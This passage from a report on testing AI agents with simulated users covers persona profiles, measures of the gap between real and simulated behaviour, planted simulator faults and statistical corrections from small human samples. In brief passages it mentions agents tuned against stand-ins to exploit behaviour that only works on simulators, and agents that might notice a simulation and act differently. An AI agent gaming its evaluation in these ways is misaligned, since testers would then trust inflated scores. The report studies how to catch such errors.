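*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it a profile of a real person. GPT-4o read the WildChat histories of 7,275 people and wrote up to 15 instructions for imitating each one. The instructions include examples from the person's own messages, which show the model how far to take each habit. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people".

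To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o simulate the user in 600 real conversations, once with only the task and once with the profile as well. They first removed any examples taken from the conversation being tested. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Adding the profile raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

That average includes technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. In the other four respects (personality, writing style, pacing and how the person gave information), profiles raised the average match rate from 7% to 33%, so the judge still saw a mismatch two thirds of the time. A perfect score would be too much to expect, since two real conversations by the same person would not always match either.

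Zhu and colleagues also found that models exaggerate written instructions about behaviour, some far more than others. When the prompt said the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. This may be why the persona prompt in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* made the simulated customer twice as hesitant as people.

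The exaggeration also affects scores. Zhu and colleagues removed the behavioural instructions from τ-bench's retail tasks and tested GPT-4.1 as the agent with six different models as the customer. The agent's success rate rose with every customer model, from 61% to 68% on average. When they then added profiles of real people, the rate fell by 3.5 points in the retail tasks and 3.2 points in the airline tasks. They interpret this fall as realistic friction.

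That interpretation is plausible for some of the failures. In one, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer could easily cause the same mistake. In another, the agent failed because the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions. It was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but it agreed to cancel at the first opportunity.

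The average fall is also uncertain. The largest drop, 15.5 points in retail, occurred with gpt-oss-20b, which Zhu and colleagues say ignores the part of the prompt that contains the profile. If so, the profile can hardly have caused the drop. Without that model, the average fall shrinks to 1.1 points in retail but grows to 5.3 in the airline tasks. No people attempted the tasks in this experiment, so it can't show whether the profiles brought the score closer to the one with real customers.

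### Measuring the range of behaviour

A simulator could imitate one kind of person perfectly and leave out everybody else. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to detect this. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

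If P(c) is the share of real conversations in group c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the gap between the two populations is

JS(P, Q) = ½ · D(P ‖ M) + ½ · D(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that kept Diplodocus close to human play. The gap is zero if both populations have the same share in every group. It grows when simulators leave out behaviour that is common among people, and also when they invent behaviour that is rare among them. To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same group. They picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

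| Compared with real users | Gap in coding | Gap in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B, mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

In coding, even the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as another group of real users did, and in writing about 20 times as much. When simulating coding users, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users write, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. UserLM-8B came closest to real users in writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so its result may overstate how realistic it is.

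In the mixed populations, the researchers chose one of the two simulators at random for each conversation. Mixing helped only slightly, and not at all when the two simulators already behaved alike. Many simulators do, so adding more models to the population does not necessarily add more kinds of people.

Part of the measured gap may come from the assistants, because the real people had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to a version of Qwen3.5. People complain more when they get bad answers, so even a perfect simulated user would behave differently with a better assistant. The comparison between two groups of real people doesn't include this effect, because both groups had used ChatGPT.

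### What a high score can hide

By October 2026, the best scores on some of these tests were close to the maximum. *MIMESIS* describes a specially trained simulated user that scored 94.0 out of 100 on RealUserSim's matching test, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 80.6. Simulators have reached only about 80 on the User-Sim Index when its survey is left out, so the 94 reflects the choice of test as much as the quality of the simulator.

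Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give a stronger reason to distrust a single headline figure. They planted ten faults in a simulated user that worked with agents on products such as web apps and games. One version pursued the wrong goal, another quit early, and another approved broken work. They then checked whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three methods each detected five or six of the ten faults, while the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none.

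Even the best measure in the VISTA method almost always scored a group of simulated users who approved broken work above a group of sound ones. A tester who used it to choose a simulator would therefore tend to pick the one most likely to inflate agents' scores.

The User-Sim Index was developed for customer service, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested only its behavioural part, without the outcome calibration error. Their result therefore does not prove that the whole index would fail. Including agents' success rates might have exposed some of the faults. The team's own method detected all ten, but they had designed both the method and the faults.

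Their method also shows how a fault can make a simulator look more human. Without the fault, the simulated users wrote more messages per conversation than people did. When the researchers cut the conversations short, the average length and the mix of message types both moved closer to the human ones. None of the measures that compared whole populations detected the fault, and a measure that checked individual conversations for the person's requirements detected it only slightly more often than chance.

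The researchers also compared six simulators without planted faults. The one that most closely resembled people was not the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions.

### Reacting to an agent that the records don't contain

A simulator can write more like a person while its reactions stay almost unchanged. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested simulators that could look up real users' messages as examples. The examples brought the wording closer to that of real users for 11 of 12 models. On each of three measures of how users give feedback, the examples helped only 3 of 10 models.

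Reactions matter most in a strategic test because the tested agent is always new and may do things no earlier agent did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's past sellers always claimed between 40 and 60 out of 100, and that buyers accepted 95% of those claims. One simulated buyer accepts any claim 95% of the time. Another accepts claims up to 60 at the same rate and refuses anything higher. Both match the shop's records. A new seller who claims 80 earns an average of 76 from the first buyer and nothing from the second, while a seller who claims 60 averages 57 from either, so the tester can't determine from the records which seller is better.

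A profile can also record a reaction to the old agent as a character trait. Someone who complained throughout a conversation with a poor agent may look like a habitual complainer. A simulator based on that profile will keep complaining even when the new agent does everything right. This was one of the ten faults that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a simulator can cope with a new agent. In the study, run at Google, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, in 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and had a degraded search function. Participants did not know there were two assistants, according to a blog post of the same name (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). After each task, they rated how they had felt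 at every step. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one.

The researchers then used a method called counterfactual validation. They gave a simulator only the conversations with the good assistant, had it talk to the bad one, and checked whether its behaviour changed as people's had. They tried this with two simulators. One was a Gemini model further trained on the conversations, and the other looked up three similar conversations before writing each message. A third simulator had only a written prompt, which included an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed.

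The simulator with only a prompt stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The two that had learned from real conversations became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. This is encouraging, because neither had seen a conversation with the bad assistant.

None of the three wrote convincingly like a person, however. A detector trained on real and simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average 0.4% chance of being human, and even a simple program that looked only at words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. The two better simulators reacted in a roughly human way but didn't sound human. For a strategic test, that may be better than sounding human but reacting unrealistically, unless the agent detects the difference and changes its behaviour.

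The evidence for realistic reactions has limits. A language model judged the simulated shoppers' frustration, but its judgments of real shoppers correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with what those shoppers reported. Human observers did no better, so frustration seems hard to read from a transcript. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The change in how often people accepted a recommendation, which matters most to a shop, was not statistically significant among the real participants. The study also tested only one kind of bad assistant, which was incompetent rather than cunning.

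The same method would suit strategic tests well. A tester could fit a simulated buyer to records of people bargaining with moderate sellers, then compare its reactions to aggressive sellers with records of how people reacted to them. In the invented example, even a few human responses to a claim of 80 would show which simulated buyer was wrong.

Nobody has yet tested the methods described here in this way. WildChat's users were talking to an assistant that had nothing to gain by cheating them, and ConvApparel asked its participants only to shop as if they meant to buy. Neither dataset contains people with money or status at stake who learn how an agent behaves and adapt to it, such as a supplier the agent has cheated once or a government that has watched its rival back down.

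## Correcting a simulated score with a small human sample

A tester who can't make stand-ins realistic can still measure how wrong they are. She runs a few tasks with both stand-ins and people, then uses the difference in scores to correct the score from all the other tasks. This applies a general method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Astronomers, for example, can have people classify some galaxy images as spiral or not and have a computer classify many more. They then correct the computer's count of spirals using its errors on the images that people also classified. For averages, this is the same calculation as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have long used.

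### The corrected score

Let S be 1 if the agent succeeds on a task with a stand-in and 0 if it fails, and let H be the same for a person. The tester runs N tasks with stand-ins only and n further tasks both ways. Then

corrected score = average of S over the N tasks + average of (H − S) over the n tasks.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 76% of 1,000 tasks with simulated people. On 100 further tasks, it succeeds 64% of the time with real people and 77% with simulated people. The corrected score is 0.76 + (0.64 − 0.77) = 0.63.

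This score is right on average no matter how unrealistic the stand-ins are. The expected value of the simulated average is E(S) and that of the average difference is E(H) − E(S), so they add up to E(H), the agent's success rate with people. This holds only if the tester draws both sets of tasks at random from the same source and did not build the stand-ins from the human results on the 100 tasks. Stand-ins built from those results would match people unusually well on those tasks, and the correction would be too small.

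The two averages come from separate tasks, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(H − S)/n.

A pass/fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). Var(S)/N is therefore 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000, or about 0.0002, which is so small that running more simulated tasks would hardly help. The other part depends on ρ, the correlation between H and S across tasks:

Var(H − S) = Var(H) + Var(S) − 2ρ · √(Var(H) · Var(S)).

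With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.2304 + 0.1771 − 0.2020 = 0.2055. Dividing by 100 and adding 0.0002 gives a variance of 0.0022 and a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.2304/100), or 4.8 points, so adding a thousand simulated tasks reduces it by 0.1 points. With ρ = 0.7, the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

### Giving the simulation less weight

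If the correlation in this example is below about 0.48, the corrected score is less precise than the human results alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem with a weight, λ:

weighted score = average of H over the n tasks + λ · (average of S over the N tasks − average of S over the n tasks).

In the example, the stand-ins give 77% on the 100 tasks that people also attempted and 76% on the other 1,000. The 100 tasks were apparently a little easier than usual, so the human result of 64% is probably a little too high. The weight determines how much to lower it. With λ = 1, the score is 63%, as before, and with λ = 0 it stays at 64%. The most precise choice is

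λ = Cov(H, S) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(S)],

which gives a variance of

Var(H)/n · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

With ρ = 0.5, the best weight is 0.52, the score is 63.5% and the standard error is 4.2 points. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for several correlations.

| Correlation across tasks | Tasks in 100 where people and stand-ins give different results | People alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
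|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Simulation adds precision only when its scores rise and fall with human scores from task to task. The stand-ins' average error doesn't appear in the variance formula. If an agent sells things and every stand-in pays exactly $10 more than a person would, the stand-ins are ideal for this purpose despite their large bias, because the correction removes the $10 and the sales still show which tasks are hard. Stand-ins that match the human average exactly add no precision if their results on individual tasks are unrelated to people's results.

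Chance limits this agreement even for perfect stand-ins. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, two runs with the same person will often have different results. The curve fitted earlier to GPT-4o's retail results in τ-bench implies a correlation of only 0.4 between two single runs of the same task. At that correlation, 100 human tasks would be worth about 117 in this design, even if the stand-in behaved exactly like people. If the tester instead runs each task ten times with stand-ins and uses the average as S, the correlation with a single human run rises to 0.59, and the 100 human tasks are worth about 146. Once she has a thousand simulated tasks, repeating them is a better use of computing than adding new ones.

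The tester also has to estimate λ from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the method of Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic is sure to improve on using the human data alone only when samples are large, although the latter write that it always does. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighted version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human results. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 results and 0.24 for 20. Estimating λ and the score from the same results also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. A tester can avoid this by splitting the human results in half, using each half to set the weight for the other and averaging the two scores, but with 20 results this raises the threshold to 0.35.

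### What simulated research subjects have added

Social scientists have tried this with language models that answer surveys or take part in experiments. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. They added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

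*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain of up to 14% in two surveys. The correction had a much larger effect on bias. Simulated answers alone gave estimates off by 24% to 86%, and correction reduced this to below 5%. When the number of human responses was fixed, using most of them for the correction worked far better than using most of them to train the model to answer more like people.

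The human responses alone would also have given an unbiased estimate. Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the correction reliably still needs the simulation. In many tests, the researcher won't need it. The method is more attractive when each human trial is expensive and the simulation predicts its result well. In robotics, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired real and simulated trials of a robot arm and needed 20% to 25% fewer real ones (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

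A simpler approach is to check once that simulated people resemble real ones and then trust them without correction. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't support firm conclusions, because errors that are small on average can still correlate with what is being studied. They cite an example in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals from an analysis of its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. More simulated data would not fix this. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) notes that when simulated responses are plentiful, most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample used for the correction, so an interval that omits this uncertainty is too narrow.

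### A different agent has a different error

The correction estimates the error for one agent with one population, and a new version of the agent may have a different error. In the invented bargaining example from the start of the report, stand-ins inflate the score by 2.75 points for a seller who claims 55 and by 40 points for a seller who claims 80. Suppose a developer measures the correction with the first seller, then tunes that seller against the stand-ins until it claims 80. The tuned seller's simulated score is 72, and the old correction lowers this to 69.25. With people it earns 32, 20 points less than the original seller.

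Tuning tends to cause this kind of problem because it favors whatever earns more with the stand-ins, including behavior that works only on them. The same happens on a smaller scale when a developer tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. That score is probably higher than the prompt would get with people. If she instead picks the prompt with the highest corrected score, using the same 100 human tasks every time, she will favor prompts that happened to do well on those tasks, so she needs a fresh human sample to evaluate the winner.

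People may also change their behaviour when the agent changes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated users when to ask questions. Some of what it learned carried over to people, but they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. The simulation's simple model of impatience didn't capture this change. The paper hypothesizes that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. A correction measured with the untrained assistant would have missed the change.

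A correction for one agent also can't show which of two agents is better. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 72% of the simulated tasks, and nobody has tested it with people. Subtracting the first agent's 13-point correction from both scores gives 63% and 59%, so the first agent still leads by four points. But if the stand-ins inflate the second agent's score by only five points, its real success rate is 67%, which is higher than the first agent's 63%.

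The tester therefore needs human results for both agents, and many of them if the scores are close. If each weighted score has a standard error of 4.2 points and the samples are independent, the lead has a standard error of 5.9. The tester would need almost nine times as many tasks of both kinds for a four-point lead to be twice its standard error. Running both agents on the same tasks helps, because a hard task usually lowers both scores. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that estimates a difference between two conditions directly, with a separate weight for each. In its example, the best way to spend $5,000 is to recruit 970 people instead of 1,000 and buy predictions for 7,500 more, which cuts the standard error by more than a quarter. But the example uses generated data in which predictions and answers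 correlate at roughly 0.64 and 0.77, about twice the correlation implied by the moral-dilemma study.

Checking the quality of simulated users does not replace testing both agents with people. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made simulated users favour one agent, their ranking measure was the best at detecting the bias. It scored an unbiased set of conversations above a biased one 84% of the time when half of the relevant conversations were biased, but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when a tenth were.

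The correction also applies only to the kind of people in the sample. In the dialect study described earlier, a correction based on speakers of Standard American English would have barely changed the score, leaving it about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Finally, a corrected average says little about rare events. As in the crisis wargame, a small human sample may include nobody who reacts disastrously.

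### What a tester should report

A reader can judge a corrected score only if the tester also reports the figures behind it: the simulated and human scores, the correlation between them, and the number of tasks of each kind. The report should also describe the human participants, including how the tester recruited them, whether they pursued their own goals or assigned ones, and whether they knew they were dealing with an AI.

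The smaller set of human tasks that Zhou and colleagues recommended in the customer-service study should also cover every domain. If a tester picks these tasks by hand, the correction will be invalid, because the simulator's error on them may not be typical. She can sort the tasks into groups by domain and difficulty, draw some at random from each group and weight the results by group size. Zhou and colleagues also advise using separate human conversations for improving a simulator and for evaluating it.

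The tester should report results with several simulators, because changing only the simulator moved one agent's success rate by up to nine points. If the simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but they may all share the same error. The tester should also count refusals separately. In *MIMESIS*, an untrained agent scored 57.5 on a persuasion task when GPT-5.6 played the target and zero when Claude Opus 5 did, because Opus 5 refused the role. Averaging the two scores would make the agent look half as persuasive for a reason unrelated to its ability.

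If the test compares agents, the report should state whether the simulated ranking holds in the human sample and how uncertain each lead is. A human sample too small to distinguish two agents does not confirm their simulated order, even if it shows the same order.

Results for subgroups need a larger sample than the overall score. If 20 of the 100 people belong to a group, the standard error of the agent's success rate with that group is about 11 points, so even a gap as large as that between the two dialect groups could easily be due to chance. A tester who expects such differences should recruit more people from the smaller groups and weight the results when calculating the overall score.

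Some tests can't include a human sample, for example because they measure whether an agent can talk people out of their savings. The tester then can't estimate the correction, and should present the score as a result about the simulated people only.
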